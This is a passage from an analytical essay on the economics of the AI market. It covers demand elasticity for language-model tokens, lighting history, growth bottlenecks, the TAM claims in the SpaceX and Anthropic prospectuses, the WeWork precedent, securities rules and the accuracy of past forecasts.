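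The early data are thin. Fouquet and Pearson extrapolated national gas use from London's for much of the century, omitted some negative income estimates, and warn that the elasticities could be artefacts of their method. The figures in their table imply that people spent 0.5 percent of their income on light in 1800, but they write that it was about 1 percent. The rise and later fall in total spending also appear in the raw figures, so they do not depend on the statistical model.

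An analyst in 1890 with a century of records would have found an elasticity above 1 in every decade. If they had projected it forward, they would have predicted that the market would grow with every price cut, but that stopped being true at about that time.

### Language models so far

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, made the most careful attempt to measure the elasticity for language models. Their data come largely from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. Better models both cost more and sell more, which hides how much high prices reduce sales. To avoid this problem, they compared companies that host the same open model, one that anyone may download and run. Because the model is identical, differences in the hosts' sales should mostly reflect price.

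Ignoring differences between models gave an elasticity estimate of 0.55. Comparing hosts of the same model raised it to 1.08, and the strictest version gave 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.5. A 90 percent price cut would halve spending at the low end of that range and more than triple it at the high end.

Even 1.11 is too high for the market as a whole, because a host that cuts its price wins customers from other hosts. If every host cuts prices at once, none of them gains customers this way. Demirer and colleagues therefore conclude that cheaper tokens probably do not raise total spending in the short run. The response could be much larger over several years, since firms take time to decide what to use the models for.

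The long-run record is hard to read because the product keeps changing. The price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, according to Demirer and colleagues, yet the average price paid per token hardly moved, because buyers switched to better models. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) separates the two effects with the equation

p = ωf(q) − δt

Here p is the price per token, t the number of tokens sold and q the model's quality. The function f rises with quality, and ω and δ are positive constants. Revenue is t × p, or ωf(q)t − δt². It peaks when t reaches ωf(q)/(2δ). Selling more tokens beyond that reduces revenue, and only a better model raises the peak. The straight-line relation between price and quantity is an assumption, but a useful one, because the same theory assumes a "potentially unlimited range" of tasks and still gives a maximum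 revenue for any given quality.

More recent figures come from Vercel, a cloud company whose gateway passes developers' requests on to many models. More than 200,000 teams had used it by the spring of 2026. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) shows that in June the number of tokens rose by 29 percent and spending by 27 percent, while the price per token stayed about flat. Vercel reported the following month that in July the average price fell by 13.6 percent and spending rose by 37 percent. Charles (2026) puts July's growth in tokens at 59 percent in *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%*.

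Spending rose while the price fell, but this doesn't prove that demand is elastic, because the number of tokens had already grown by 29 percent in June without a price cut. If the price cut caused all the growth in July, the elasticity is above 3. If tokens would have grown by 29 percent again anyway, the cut explains only the remaining 23 percent, and the elasticity is about 1.4. If they would have grown by 45 percent anyway, the elasticity is about 0.6. Demand is elastic only if tokens would have grown by less than about 37 percent in July at June's prices, and nobody knows whether they would have.

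The average price also fell partly because customers moved work to cheap open models, rather than paying less for the same model. Some of the growth may have come from Vercel gaining customers. Its figures are good evidence that demand for AI was growing very fast in 2026, but they only weakly support the idea that price cuts were the reason.

### Whether people ever have enough

Lighting also gives a partial answer to whether wants are endless. Fouquet and Pearson estimate that a 10 percent rise in income led people to use 33 percent more light in the 1880s and 1890s, but only 3 percent more by 2000. *Lessons from energy history for climate policy* (Fouquet 2016) describes a similar pattern for British energy services in general, with the response to income rising and then falling as the country grew richer. People kept wanting more light, and use per person more than quadrupled between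 1950 and 2000, but they spent a shrinking share of their income on it, which matters more to a seller than how much light they used.

AI may be different because it is not a single service. A firm that has all the translation it needs can use the same model to write software. In late 2025 some uses already seemed close to saturated in quality. Demirer and colleagues found that customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation but only $0.17 for translation. Nine tenths of all tokens came from models that scored below about 0.6 on an index where the best scored above 0.7, so for much of their work buyers would not pay extra for a better model.

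Human reading time does not limit the number of tokens either, since software agents can use any number before a person sees the result. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that coding agents used 41,000 tokens per request in March 2026 and 118,000 in October, while quality-adjusted prices fell. The paper attempts to estimate how much of this increase was a response to price, but does not establish even the direction of the effect. More capable models also attract harder jobs, which need more tokens at any price.

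A survey cannot be used to find out whether such uses will keep appearing, because researchers can only ask about uses they can think of. In 1800, for example, nobody could have asked Londoners how much they would pay to watch football under floodlights.

### Buyers' money and sellers' computers

Income limits how much people can spend, however much they want. If AI spending of $1 trillion a year grew by 40 percent annually while world GDP grew by 5 percent from $111 trillion, AI spending would pass a tenth of GDP in a little over eight years and equal all of it in about sixteen, so its growth would have to slow well before then.

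Individual companies reach their budget limits sooner. Vercel reports that Uber used up its yearly budget for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, soon after the first quarter of 2026. Vercel still found that customers' spending on working applications rose in May, while more customers sent routine jobs to cheaper models. A company can raise its budget if the tool is worth the cost, so using up a budget early does not necessarily mean that demand has peaked.

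Sellers also have limited computing power. Large cloud companies keep describing demand as "significantly ahead of supply", according to the investment firm Activant Capital. During such a shortage, nobody can tell from sales records how large the market could get. When every server is busy, a seller that cuts its price cannot serve anyone new, so its sales depend on how many servers it has, and demand could be slightly larger than those sales or ten times larger. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) adds that limited capacity may stop any one company from taking the whole market.

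Peterson's figures allow a rough estimate of this limit. In 2025, OpenAI earned about $20 billion a year on 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity. Its planned sites would bring it to about 9.6 gigawatts by the end of 2028, enough for roughly $100 billion a year at the same revenue per gigawatt. At that rate, the $1.32 trillion that OpenAI needs in Peterson's demanding case would take about 125 gigawatts, around a quarter of average US electricity use. Better chips or more valuable work would reduce the capacity needed, and lower prices would increase it.

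### Competition and the seller's share

More computing power raises the limit on supply, but it also gives rivals a reason to cut prices to fill their servers. In a competitive market, the price tends towards the cost of supplying the product, including a normal return on investment. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. A standard measure of market concentration fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years, roughly the change from two sellers of equal size to five. Du also found that prices began falling faster in May 2024 and attributes this to competition. The statistical test can date the change but cannot identify its cause, and cheaper chips or more efficient models could have contributed.

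Growth in use can therefore bring in little extra money. Peterson notes that OpenAI nearly doubled the tokens it supplied through Vercel's gateway between June and July 2026, but their value at published prices rose by only about 15 percent.

Some sellers have resisted the pressure to cut prices. Vercel reports that in July, Anthropic received 65 percent of the spending on the gateway for 30 percent of the tokens, at 4.4 times the average price of its rivals. Peterson points out that running an open model still requires expensive computers, and that the companies now giving models away could stop once they catch up with the leaders.

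Most of what sellers lose to competition goes to users. Caoui (2025) used people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers to estimate that the average user's consumer surplus rose by 38 to 54 percent between 2024 and 2025, or by $37 to $53 a month. The estimate is preliminary, but the increase alone is about twice the price of a typical $20 monthly subscription.

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), Nordhaus estimated that innovators across the American economy kept about 2.2 percent of the social value of their innovations. Schumpeterian profits, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, are those a firm earns from an innovation on top of a normal return. Nordhaus reasoned that an innovation lowers costs, that the innovator at first keeps part of the saving by cutting its price by less than its costs fell, and that imitators then gradually reduce this advantage.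 Rising productivity would therefore raise profits if innovators kept most of the savings, and lower prices if competition passed the savings on.

Using data on US businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001, Nordhaus estimated that innovators at first keep around 7 percent of the value of their innovations, and that this extra profit shrinks by about 20 percent a year. At a discount rate of 9 percent a year, an innovation that saves society $100 a year forever is worth $100 / 0.09, or about $1,111. The innovator's extra profit starts at $7 a year and shrinks by 20 percent annually, so it is worth $7 / (0.09 + 0.20), or about $24, which is 2.2 percent of the total. A later version, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus 2005), adds estimates for major industries and again concludes that the share is tiny.

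The 2.2 percent is a share of value kept as extra profit, so it does not limit revenue. Most of an AI company's revenue pays for chips, electricity and staff, so its sales could equal a much larger share of the benefit. The dental billing company's price, for example, is 24 percent of what its customers gain. The 2.2 percent figure matters more for the companies' valuations. In Peterson's demanding case, OpenAI and Anthropic together produce about $697 billion of spare cash a year by the tenth year. If all of that were extra profit and equalled 2.2 percent of the value they created, AI would have to benefit society by about $32 trillion a year.

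An average for a whole economy can also be very inaccurate for a single industry. It includes many ideas that nobody could charge for, whereas the leading AI companies keep their best models secret and few rivals can afford to train equally good ones. But Demirer and colleagues found that the most-used model on OpenRouter usually held that position for only a few months, which suggests that an AI company's advantage may shrink much faster than 20 percent a year.

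### Tasks that hold back the rest

If the dental billing tool became perfect and free, a practice would save the $40,000 a year it pays its clerk, which is less than 7 percent of its $600,000 in insurance claims. The practice could not treat many more patients, because a filling would still take the dentist as long as before. Economists call the dentist's work a weak link, a task that limits output however well everything else goes.

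Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply this to the whole economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. Their model depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. Total output Y, raised to the power (σ−1)/σ, is then the sum of one term for each task, and each term's share of the sum equals that task's share of costs.

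Now let AI do some of the tasks infinitely well, and let their share of costs be s. The exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the terms for those tasks shrink to zero and the sum falls to 1 − s of its old value. Solving for output gives

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2 percent of US GDP. Jones and Tonetti use a figure of one third of GDP for all cognitive work, which is half of the share that goes to labour.

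| σ | Gain in GDP from infinitely productive software | Gain from infinitely productive cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, at which they estimate the second gain to be 18 percent. As the table shows, the result is very sensitive to σ. Their estimates of how quickly machines took over tasks in the past also rest on answers from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a measurement they call "heroic".

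In the model, if total output stays the same, σ is also the price elasticity of demand for each task. At 0.3, a 90 percent fall in the price of a task cuts spending on it to a fifth of its previous level. AI sellers would therefore lose revenue by doing the same work ever more cheaply, and could grow only by raising output or taking on more kinds of work.

### If AI makes the economy larger

By taking on more kinds of work, AI could also raise everyone's income and so increase what buyers can spend. Today's GDP therefore doesn't cap the market. If AI doubled world output and AI sellers kept the same share of that output, their revenue would double.

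Jones and Tonetti built a version of their model in which machines also help with research, so that automation produces ideas and the ideas lead to more automation. If machines improve at the pace typical of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would otherwise be. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so the equations stop describing a real economy at that point.

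Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that machines must take over the vast majority of the weak links, or bottlenecks, before growth speeds up much. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously each group takes these bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor (2026), in the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest scenario the post attributes to Jones. The prediction is higher because Bayesian Investor expects automation to come much sooner.

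The economy can grow without giving the owners of machines a larger share of income. In Jones and Tonetti's model, capital owners' share of national income rises to 100 percent if machines eventually do everything. If people must always do even 3 percent of tasks, that share falls towards zero, because human work is scarce and earns nearly all the income. In either case, AI companies would receive only part of capital's share, since capital includes all buildings and machines.

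At the historical pace of automation, growth would look the same for about 75 years whether or not machines could eventually do everything. The faster pace would be visible much sooner, because growth would exceed 6 percent in 2030. The US economy has grown by about 2 percent a year per person for a century and a half.

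## What company filings claim about the AI market

SpaceX and Anthropic each estimated the AI market at tens of trillions of dollars in the prospectus for its initial public offering, SpaceX in May 2026 and Anthropic in October. Both started mainly from money that businesses and workers already receive, and treated it as money that AI companies could compete for, so neither estimate depends on an economic boom.

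### SpaceX's seven lines

SpaceX reached its market estimate of $28.5 trillion by adding seven amounts, which Fortune (2026) lists. The company named its outside sources but described its method only in general terms. Cape Fear Advisors tried to reproduce each amount from those sources in *SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM*, an analysis for investors, and the last column gives the results.

| Line | SpaceX's figure | Cape Fear Advisors' reconstruction |
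|---|---|---|
| Space | $370 billion | Drawn from estimates by the research firm Novaspace |
| Starlink broadband | $870 billion | 1.75 billion households × $42 a month = $882 billion a year |
| Starlink mobile | $740 billion | 6.5 billion devices × $9.50 a month = $741 billion a year |
| AI infrastructure | $2.4 trillion | 126.5 million AI chips × $3.33 an hour × 7,008 hours = $2.95 trillion |
| Consumer AI subscriptions | $760 billion | 5.5 billion people × $11.75 a month = $776 billion a year |
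| Digital advertising | $600 billion | Present worldwide spending on online advertising |
| Enterprise applications | $22.7 trillion | One estimate of the world's digital economy |

(The lines add up to $28.44 trillion. SpaceX seems to have rounded its subtotals before adding them.)

For the two Starlink lines, SpaceX took the number of households and devices from outside firms and based prices partly on its own expectations. Cape Fear Advisors reports that Omdia and Ericsson, two of the firms SpaceX cites, expect fixed broadband providers worldwide to take in $400 billion to $470 billion in 2030, about half of SpaceX's figure. A TAM can reasonably exceed a forecast, because it assumes that every household buys. The assumed price of $42 a month is harder to defend. Starlink's monthly revenue per customer fell from $99 in 2023 to $66 in early 2026 as it expanded into poorer markets, and most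 of the households it has yet to reach are in such markets. At $20 a month, the broadband line would be $420 billion.

The mobile estimate is less plausible. SpaceX describes the service as a supplement that fills gaps in ordinary phone networks' coverage. The $740 billion figure depends on someone paying $9.50 a month for every phone outside China and Russia, on top of the normal phone bill, including the phones of people who never leave a city. Cape Fear Advisors cites forecasts of $15 billion to $30 billion for the entire satellite-to-phone market in 2030.

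The infrastructure line combines a chip count for 2030 with a rental price from 2025. The chip count is based on a forecast of data centre power demand by the research organisation RAND. The rental price had already fallen from about $8 an hour in early 2023 to $3.33 in 2025. If it fell to $1.75 by 2030, which Cape Fear Advisors considers consistent with the trend, the $2.4 trillion would shrink to about $1.3 trillion. SpaceX gives no year for the total, so it is unclear which year's price should be used.

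These lines also leave out the cost of serving customers. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that SpaceX would need to invest $850 billion to $900 billion by 2030 to win modest shares, mostly 5 to 10 percent, of the six smaller lines, and that it will probably have $200 billion to $275 billion. Mauboussin and Callahan's stricter definition of TAM counts only sales that earn more than the cost of capital, and SpaceX has not shown how much of its total would qualify.

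### The $22.7 trillion for enterprise applications

Enterprise applications, meaning software and AI services for businesses, make up four fifths of the total, so even large errors in the six smaller lines would hardly affect it. Halving all six would reduce the total by only 10 percent.

Cape Fear Advisors traces the $22.7 trillion to a report by the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body. SpaceX lists the report among its sources, and the report gives the same figure for the world's digital economy. The figure covers all activity "reliant on, significantly enhanced, or enabled by digital technologies", including online shopping, digital banking and telecommunications. If a supermarket sells $100 of groceries through its website, the sale is part of the digital economy, but the supermarket may spend only a dollar or two of the $100 on software.

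If Cape Fear Advisors is right about the source, the line has two further problems. SpaceX says its estimates exclude China and Russia, but $22.7 trillion is the figure for the whole world. Either the company forgot to subtract the two countries from its largest line, or it calculated the same number another way. The digital economy also includes data centres, internet access and online advertising, so SpaceX would have counted much of its other AI and Starlink revenue twice.

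Some double counting is likely whatever the source. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent computing capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, until May 2029. If a bank pays Anthropic to review loan applications, the payment belongs under enterprise applications, and the part that Anthropic passes on to SpaceX as rent counts again under AI infrastructure. (The rent also equals four fifths of SpaceX's entire revenue in 2025. The company's best AI customer so far is a rival for the largest part of its claimed market.)

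If the market is defined more narrowly as enterprise software, it would be worth $1.1 trillion to $1.4 trillion in 2030, according to Gartner and IDC forecasts collected by Cape Fear Advisors. Using that range instead of the $22.7 trillion would reduce SpaceX's total to about $7 trillion, even if one accepts every other line. That total may be too low, since AI could do work that no enterprise software does today. But to justify a higher one, SpaceX would have to specify that work and what customers would pay for it.

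Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University who values companies for a wide public audience, calls a $22 trillion market for SpaceX's AI business "more hallucination than estimate" in the slides *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026). He accepts that AI will have a big market and that a company's value depends partly on market size, but he complains that founders, venture capitalists and bankers have turned TAM into a "gaming tool".

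### Anthropic's $40 trillion

According to *‘Too Big to Ignore’ in AI. Anthropic, SK Hynix & Meta* (Parekh, 2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal analysis, Anthropic's prospectus cites the more than $40 trillion that knowledge workers around the world earned in 2025, rather than a sum of product markets. Knowledge workers are people who mainly handle information, such as programmers, lawyers and accountants. Parekh notes that Anthropic describes the figure as "directional" and does not call it a TAM.

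A wage total is the number of workers multiplied by their average wage. One billion people earning $40,000 each would earn $40 trillion in total, as would 800 million earning $50,000. Both combinations look high, because $40,000 is well above average pay in most of the world and a billion people is more than a quarter of the world's workforce. The definition of a knowledge worker therefore has to be broad. Adding or removing 100 million people, such as teachers or shop managers, at $40,000 each changes the total by $4 trillion.

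A comparison with world output also suggests that the figure is near the top of the plausible range. World GDP is between $111 trillion and $120 trillion, depending on the source, so $40 trillion is 33 to 36 percent of it. Jones and Tonetti used one third of GDP as the share for all cognitive work in the United States. The $40 trillion figure would therefore require knowledge work to earn at least as large a share of income worldwide as it does in the US, although poorer countries have many more farmers and labourers. Still, rich countries account for much of the world's income, so the figure is not drastically different from other estimates.

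The figure reported for Anthropic in August was $30 trillion, and wage growth cannot explain an increase of a third in two months. 陆 (2026) points out in *硅谷观察｜Anthropic的30万亿美元叙事*, an article in the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, that by mid-September Anthropic had not explained how it reached the $30 trillion figure.

The wording of the reports suggests that the estimate may have risen from $30 trillion in August to $40 trillion in October because Anthropic stopped limiting it to work that AI could do. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*, describes the August figure as the full scope of work that AI models could complete. The October figure is everything that knowledge workers earned, whether or not AI could do their jobs. If so, the two figures would imply that AI could do three quarters of the work. Anthropic may instead have widened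 its definition of a knowledge worker or used newer wage data. Dropping the condition would remove a guess about technology, but it would also make the figure less relevant to what Anthropic can sell.

### From software budgets to payrolls

The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's industry code as 7372, which US regulators use for packaged software. Businesses have usually bought such software out of their technology budgets, and sellers have usually measured their markets by adding up those budgets.

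Investors began using a different measure before either company filed. In 2024, the venture capital firm Foundation Capital popularised the phrase "service as software", a reversal of "software as a service", the industry's name for programs rented online. It argued that AI companies would sell finished work and so compete for the $4.6 trillion that businesses spend on certain salaries and outsourced services. In early 2025, Marc Benioff, the head of the business software company Salesforce, put the market for what he calls digital labour at $3 trillion to $12 trillion. In April 2025, Mechanize, a start-up that builds training environments for AI agents and wants to automate all work, counted all wages as its potential market, about $18 trillion a year in the US and $60 trillion worldwide.

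Mechanize's $60 trillion is thirteen times Foundation Capital's $4.6 trillion from a year earlier, and nearly all of the increase comes from counting more kinds of jobs. Foundation Capital counted only selected office work, while Mechanize included bricklayers, nurses and cooks, whose work a language model cannot do without a capable robot. If Mechanize's figure is right, Anthropic's $40 trillion would mean that knowledge workers earn two thirds of the world's wages.

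There is a sensible argument for looking at wages. Alex Brunicki, a partner at the investment firm Backed VC, told Nolan that a product like Claude can do some programming work from start to finish, so its market is "essentially the labor market for that work output". Older business software made employees faster but seldom replaced them. Sellers usually charged per employee using it, so a customer with fewer employees bought less. AI agents weaken the link between a customer's headcount and a seller's revenue. 陆 describes a founder who used to have a team of 20 and now gets more done with a core team of two and Claude Code. A seller charging per employee would have lost nine tenths of its revenue from this founder, while one charging for work could earn more than before.

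Some customers already spend far more on AI than a normal software budget. The co-founder of NeoCognition, a Silicon Valley start-up, told 陆 that the company pays about $600,000 a month for API access to Claude. That is about $7.2 million a year, enough to employ 36 engineers at $200,000 each. The company would not necessarily have hired those engineers otherwise, since a start-up that builds AI products may buy model access as a raw material rather than as a substitute for staff.

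Programming is also an unusually easy place to start. 陆 notes that a customer can check whether code runs and passes its tests, and can calculate the saving when a six-hour task takes one hour. Better marketing ideas are much harder to value. An analyst who extrapolates from software teams' AI spending to all knowledge workers assumes that the work behind the rest of the $40 trillion will be as easy to check, which it probably won't be.

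### How much of a wage becomes revenue

An AI company usually has to charge less than the wage, as the dental billing company does, and other businesses also take a share of what the customer saves. 陆 describes a task that costs a business $100 in labour, which AI reduces to $60. Of the $40 saved, the business might keep $20, while $5 goes to a cloud provider and $5 to the company that built the specialised agent. That leaves at most $10 for the company that made the underlying model, and some of that would go to the business's own customers because of competition. The split is invented, but it shows how an accurate wage total can be ten times too large as an estimate of one industry's revenue.

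The whole step from wages to revenue needs three more numbers. If W is the wage bill, a the share of the work that AI takes over, k the price of AI as a fraction of the wage it replaces, and g the amount of that work done afterwards compared with before, then the revenue of all AI sellers is

R = W × a × k × g

The table applies this to $40 trillion. All the percentages are assumptions. The 30 percent in the second row is the price of the dental billing tool as a share of the cost of the labour it replaces.

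| Share of work that AI takes over | Price compared with the wage | Amount of that work compared with 2025 | Revenue of all AI sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | the same | $40 trillion |
| 50% | 30% | the same | $6 trillion |
| 50% | 10% | the same | $2 trillion |
| 50% | 10% | ten times as much | $20 trillion |
| 25% | 5% | the same | $0.5 trillion |

Only the top row gives the figure in Anthropic's prospectus, and reaching it would require AI to do every knowledge worker's job while saving employers nothing. The other rows differ by a factor of forty. But even $2 trillion a year would be an enormous industry, so the wage argument supports the case that AI companies have plenty of room to grow even if the market is far smaller than $40 trillion.

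The fourth row gives the best reason to think a wage bill could be too low a starting point, because a wage bill leaves out work that nobody pays a person to do today. A tenant who would not pay a lawyer $500 to check a lease might pay $5. A software company might run a security review after every change rather than once a year. But if sellers of AI charged a tenth of the wage for half of all knowledge work, customers would have to buy ten times as much of it for sellers to take in the $20 trillion that people now earn from that half. This is a price elasticity of 1 maintained over a 90 percent price cut. Demand will probably grow more than that for some tasks and much less for others, such as tax preparation, since few companies need more returns than they already file.

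Wages may also change. Employers pay today's wages partly because they have no cheaper way to get the work done. Once AI offers an alternative, some workers will accept less rather than lose their jobs, which also lowers the most an employer would pay for AI. A seller who expects to charge $12,000, or 30 percent of a $40,000 wage, would be charging 40 percent if the wage fell to $30,000. But employers pay payroll taxes and office rent too, so the full cost of employing someone is higher than the wage.

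Politics could slow the shift from wages to software. Damodaran observes that the market for AI products is largest in the scenarios where the most people lose jobs, including highly paid ones. He expects a backlash, with some countries requiring employers to keep paying the workers they replace. A dental practice that had to pay its former clerk for another two years would save nothing on wages in that time, so it would have less reason to buy the tool. Such rules would delay revenue more than they would reduce the eventual market, but an investor who has paid for rapid growth would still be worse off.

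Two companies' wage-based claims can also cover the same wages. SpaceX's and Anthropic's figures add up to more than $68 trillion, well over half of world GDP. The claims can overlap without contradiction because the definition of a TAM lets each company assume it has no rivals. But because of this overlap, investors cannot value the AI industry by adding companies' market figures together, or by assuming that each company will win a respectable share of its own estimated market.

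### The figure as a direction

Brunicki expects professional investors to treat the $40 trillion figure as a kind of mission statement, build their own forecasts from Anthropic's present markets, contracts and planned products, and pay more attention to revenue targets for the next few years. Anthropic's defenders do not claim that it will earn $40 trillion. Nolan reports that it is aiming for yearly revenue of nearly $200 billion by about 2030, which is about 0.5% of that figure.

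This defence has some merit. A company that sells software engineering by the hour has different prospects from one that sells better text editors, so an investor who sized Anthropic's market by today's software budgets might badly underestimate it. Parekh finds Anthropic's approach more artful than SpaceX's because it doesn't list product markets with a precise total.

But Anthropic could have explained that it intends to sell work as well as software without attaching a number. The number adds little for someone forecasting the next five years, because $200 billion would be a small share of either a $4 trillion or a $40 trillion market. It mainly affects people who don't make forecasts. Brunicki told Nolan that ordinary investors are more likely to take such a figure at face value, and that its sheer size can inspire them to buy.

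Some of the criticism is as careless as the claims. Fred Hickey, who edits an investment newsletter, called the $30 trillion figure absurd because US GDP is only $32.5 trillion. But Anthropic sells in many countries and the figure covers workers worldwide, so it should be compared with world GDP. By that comparison, $30 trillion is a large but possible total for wages. An investor who reads it as revenue is making mistaken assumptions about price and competition. Brunicki himself warns that customers may switch to specialised models built on cheaper open systems, which could reduce Anthropic's share even if the total market is as large as hoped.

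### WeWork's two market figures

In 2019, the office rental company WeWork similarly estimated its market first from its own price and then from its customers' existing costs. It took long leases on buildings and rented out desks for short periods, a business its prospectus described in the language of a technology company. WeWork counted about 255 million potential members in 280 cities. It charged roughly $6,300 a year per member, which put the market at $1.6 trillion, the figure Axios reports. WeWork also gave a figure of $3 trillion, based on the roughly $11,700 that employers were spending on office space for each worker.

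Both calculations use the same number of people. The $1.4 trillion difference is what employers would save by moving to WeWork, so the larger figure includes customers' savings as part of the seller's market. An AI company does the same when it presents a wage bill as potential revenue. WeWork at least had a price and also published the lower figure, so readers could see how much of the $3 trillion came from counting those savings. Anthropic could do something similar by comparing what its customers pay for a task with what they used to pay people to do it.

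Investors had valued WeWork at $47 billion in January 2019. Many of them balked at its losses and its founder's power, and the company withdrew the filing that September. A rescue the following month valued it at about $8 billion. WeWork reached the stock market in 2021 by merging with a listed company, and went bankrupt in November 2023. Its annual revenue never exceeded about $3.5 billion, around 0.2 percent of the smaller market figure.

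The market's size had little to do with the failure. Cities had plenty of office workers, but WeWork had promised landlords more rent than its members reliably paid, and the pandemic then emptied its buildings. More potential members would not have helped, because WeWork lost money on the ones it had. Its bankruptcy also doesn't show that large market claims usually end badly, since Uber claimed a market of nearly $6 trillion in the same year and survived.

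Anthropic also now takes in more revenue in a quarter than WeWork ever did in a year. Nolan recalls that in October 1999, near the height of the dot-com boom, 199 internet companies together had only $21 billion in sales and lost $6.2 billion. An investor who doubts the $40 trillion figure can still examine a large, fast-growing business, unlike buyers of most dot-com shares.

### What US rules require

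US securities law does not require companies to state a market size or set a method for estimating it, but the general rules against misleading investors still apply. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company, its directors and its banks if the prospectus misstates an important fact or omits a fact readers need to avoid being misled. Congress gave companies extra protection for forecasts in 1995, but excluded initial public offerings such as SpaceX's and Anthropic's.

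SpaceX presents its market figure as an opinion by using the phrases "We believe" and "We estimate", and that wording matters in court. In a 2015 case involving the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement merely because it proves wrong, but that it can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed the opinion. SpaceX's list of 41 sources and its warning that the estimates "may prove to be inaccurate" help protect it. A lawsuit would more likely focus on whether the company should have explained that the largest line in its estimate measures the digital economy, if it does.

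Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) review a company's prospectus before a share offering goes ahead, and can ask the company to support or change its market claims. Dorothy Lund, a law professor at Columbia University, told Axios that in theory the SEC will comment on exaggerated claims, but that this was "very unlikely here". The agency sometimes acts after an offering. In 2024, it settled a case with a small biotechnology firm over allegations that the firm had misled investors about its market potential and sales prospects. A small firm's claim about one product is easier to disprove than a claim about all the world's digital business, so the largest and vaguest figures may carry the least legal risk.

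Regulators do not vouch for the numbers in a prospectus, though some investors may assume they do. According to the cover of Anthropic's prospectus, no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Every US prospectus carries a similar notice.

Damodaran and two other business school professors, Daniel McCarthy and Maxime Cohen, have proposed that what a company has to disclose should depend on how it pitches itself to investors. A company that asks to be valued for its subscribers would have to publish details such as how many of them leave. One that emphasises a huge market would have to give the information needed to judge that claim. For SpaceX, that could mean stating the year of the estimate, the price and number of customers assumed for each line, and how much of the total it can serve with products it already sells. Publishing these figures would take the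 company almost no extra work, since its staff must have chosen most of them already to make the estimate.

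## How accurate past market and technology forecasts have been

Unlike SpaceX's $28.5 trillion figure, a forecast with a date can be proved wrong. Since the 1980s, several researchers have checked old forecasts and counted how many came true. The share ranges from 14 percent for one set of long-range technology forecasts to 80 percent for one magazine's forecasts for the coming year. Much of that difference comes from how far ahead the forecasters looked and what each researcher counted as correct, so a forecast for AI can't simply be discounted by any of these rates.

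### Growth markets that never grew

In the 1980s Steven Schnaars, a marketing professor at Baruch College, checked how accurately magazines, consultants and companies had forecast growth markets since the 1960s. His book *Megamistakes* draws on dozens of studies. About 20 percent of the forecasts proved accurate, according to The Christian Science Monitor's review, *Flawed Forecasts*. In one of the studies, from 1966, the engineering company TRW asked 27 leading scientists which future products offered the most business growth. Their predictions included a nuclear power plant on the moon in 1980 and vertical take-off aircraft as common as luxury cars by 1977, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Megamistakes* (1989).

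Schnaars and Conrad Berenson had already reviewed twenty years of technology forecasts in a 1986 article. According to a blog post, Influencer Relations' *No Alternative To Megamistakes?*, the article found that fewer than one in four were right. That is so close to the book's 20 percent that the post may have confused the two figures. Berenson and Schnaars thought many forecasters had been swayed by enthusiasm for a technology, or by the mood of the times, and had neglected the basic facts of the market.

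Schnaars found one large exception, the computer industry, where forecasts that would have been far too optimistic in any other industry kept coming true. *Quote dump for Megamistakes*, a collection of extracts from the book, includes a 1973 remark by Robert Noyce of Intel that the potential uses of microcomputers were "almost unlimited". An investor who dismissed that as hype would have been badly wrong. Schnaars argued that the forecasts held up because computers got cheaper and better every year, which kept bringing in new buyers, while change in other industries was slower and kept reversing direction.

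*How relevant are the lessons from Megamistakes*, a blog post written 25 years after the book, suggests another reason. Computing has so many uses that many industries gained from improving it, and no single group of consumers could make it fail by refusing to buy. Both explanations fit AI models better than moon bases. But they apply to computing as a whole, and many individual computer products failed.

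Forecasters do much better with existing industries and short periods. *The Accuracy of Business Week's Industry Outlook Survey* found that 80 percent of the magazine's yearly outlooks got the general direction of an industry right. The specific forecasts also beat a naive method on average in all five industries studied. Those forecasters could start from last year's sales, which nobody has for a new market.

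### Scoring forecasts by date

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical advances that they expected before the end of the century. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that a panel judged fewer than half of them to have come true in time. The share was about 80 percent in computers and communication, and no higher than 50 percent in any of the other eight fields. Albright's explanation, which resembles Schnaars's, is that the falling cost and rising power of computers were already visible in 1967, so a forecaster only had to assume that these trends would continue.

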